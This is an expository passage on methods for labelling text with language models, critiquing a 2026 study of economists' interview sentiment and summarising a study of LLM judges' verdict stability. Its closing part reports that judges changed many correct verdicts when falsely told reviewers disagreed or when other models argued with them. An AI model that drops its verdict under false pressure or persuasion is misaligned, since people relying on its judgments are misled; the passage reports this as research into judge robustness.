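A language model has a clearer advantage over counting words. In *When Certainty Is an Artifact*, Chen (2026) studied 32,625 sentences from 85 interviews with four commentators on economics and world affairs. Chen first counted negative, emphatic and hedging words in each month's interviews, then used ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite to label every sentence as positive, negative or neutral, and as emphatic, hedged or neutral. The table shows how strongly negativity correlated with certainty and with hedging from month to month.

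| Speaker | Certainty, word counts | Certainty, model labels | Hedging, word counts | Hedging, model labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Dalio | 0.851 | 0.206 | 0.868 | 0.296 |
| Cathie Wood | 0.725 | −0.514 | 0.797 | 0.679 |
| Kenneth Rogoff | 0.917 | 0.063 | 0.876 | 0.875 |
| Peter Zeihan | 0.932 | −0.223 | 0.883 | 0.722 |

Measured by word counts, all four speakers sounded more certain in their more negative months, but the model's labels show no significant link between certainty and negativity. Chen concludes that the link in the word counts was an artefact of counting words out of context. For example, Dalio's phrase "never absolutely totally confident" counts as emphatic, though it expresses doubt. Of the 547 Dalio sentences that contained an emphatic word, the model labelled 135 hedged and 88 neutral.

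Examples like this one are convincing, but the drop from 0.851 to 0.206 probably has another cause as well. Chen's formula for the monthly word scores is

score = word count × 30,000 × number of interviews / number of characters

The word count and the number of characters both cover the whole month, so dividing one by the other already adjusts for the amount of speech. Multiplying by the number of interviews then inflates every score in busy months. If Dalio spoke the same way in a month with one interview and a month with five, all his scores would be five times as high in the second. Negativity, certainty and hedging would therefore rise and fall together, as they do in the word-count columns. The model's scores are shares of sentences, so the number of interviews doesn't inflate them, and the two methods differ in more than how they score a sentence.

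Chen has no human labels to check the model's labels against. GPT-5.4 produced similar correlations on ten samples of 100 sentences, but two models can agree because they make the same mistakes. The model may itself be responding to hedging words. Dalio's statement that whoever wins the technology war "will win almost everything" is a sweeping claim, but it opens with "I think", and the model labelled it as hedged.

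The link between negativity and hedging also disappears in individual sentences. In the ten samples, their correlation was about 0.01 with either model, while negativity and certainty had a weak positive correlation of 0.12 to 0.18. A more negative month may contain more hedged sentences even if the negative sentences aren't the hedged ones, so the monthly figures can't show that these speakers hedge their negative claims. Chen didn't test an encoder, so the study is evidence against word lists but not against fine-tuned classifiers.

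### Asking the same question again

An archived encoder gives practically the same answer every time it receives the same text, and language models come close. *Is External Information Useful for Stance Detection with LLMs?* (2025) reports that the performance of eight models varied negligibly between runs at temperature zero. However, individual labels can change even when overall performance stays the same.

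*Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, measured how often individual verdicts changed in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The 14 tasks included rating texts for safety, toxicity and hedging. Repeating the same question changed between 1.1% (Claude 4.6 Opus) and 11.7% (Grok-4.1 Reasoning) of verdicts. Adding a random string to the instructions, with a note to ignore it, changed 2.4% to 11.8%, and swapping the order of two arguments changed 1.9% to 6.4%. Most of the items were deliberately borderline, so typical texts should produce fewer changes.

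The researchers did not reword the text in any of these checks because a small change of wording can alter the meaning. Their results therefore don't show whether a judge would give flat and hedged versions of a text the same label.

The study's larger figures come from tests in which the judges' verdicts were challenged. In one test, the researchers falsely told a judge for ten rounds that independent reviewers disagreed with it. On average, the nine judges changed between 19% and 71% of their verdicts, depending on the task. In another, three other language models each tried to persuade the judges with arguments adapted to their replies. At least one of the three succeeded on 62% to 91% of the items, depending on the task. Models that label survey answers don't face such challenges, so the study's smaller figures matter more for opinion research.

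Disagreement among the nine judges before any objections was the best predictor of which verdicts would change, better than asking one judge repeatedly. When choosing texts to label by hand, researchers could therefore oversample those on which several models disagree.
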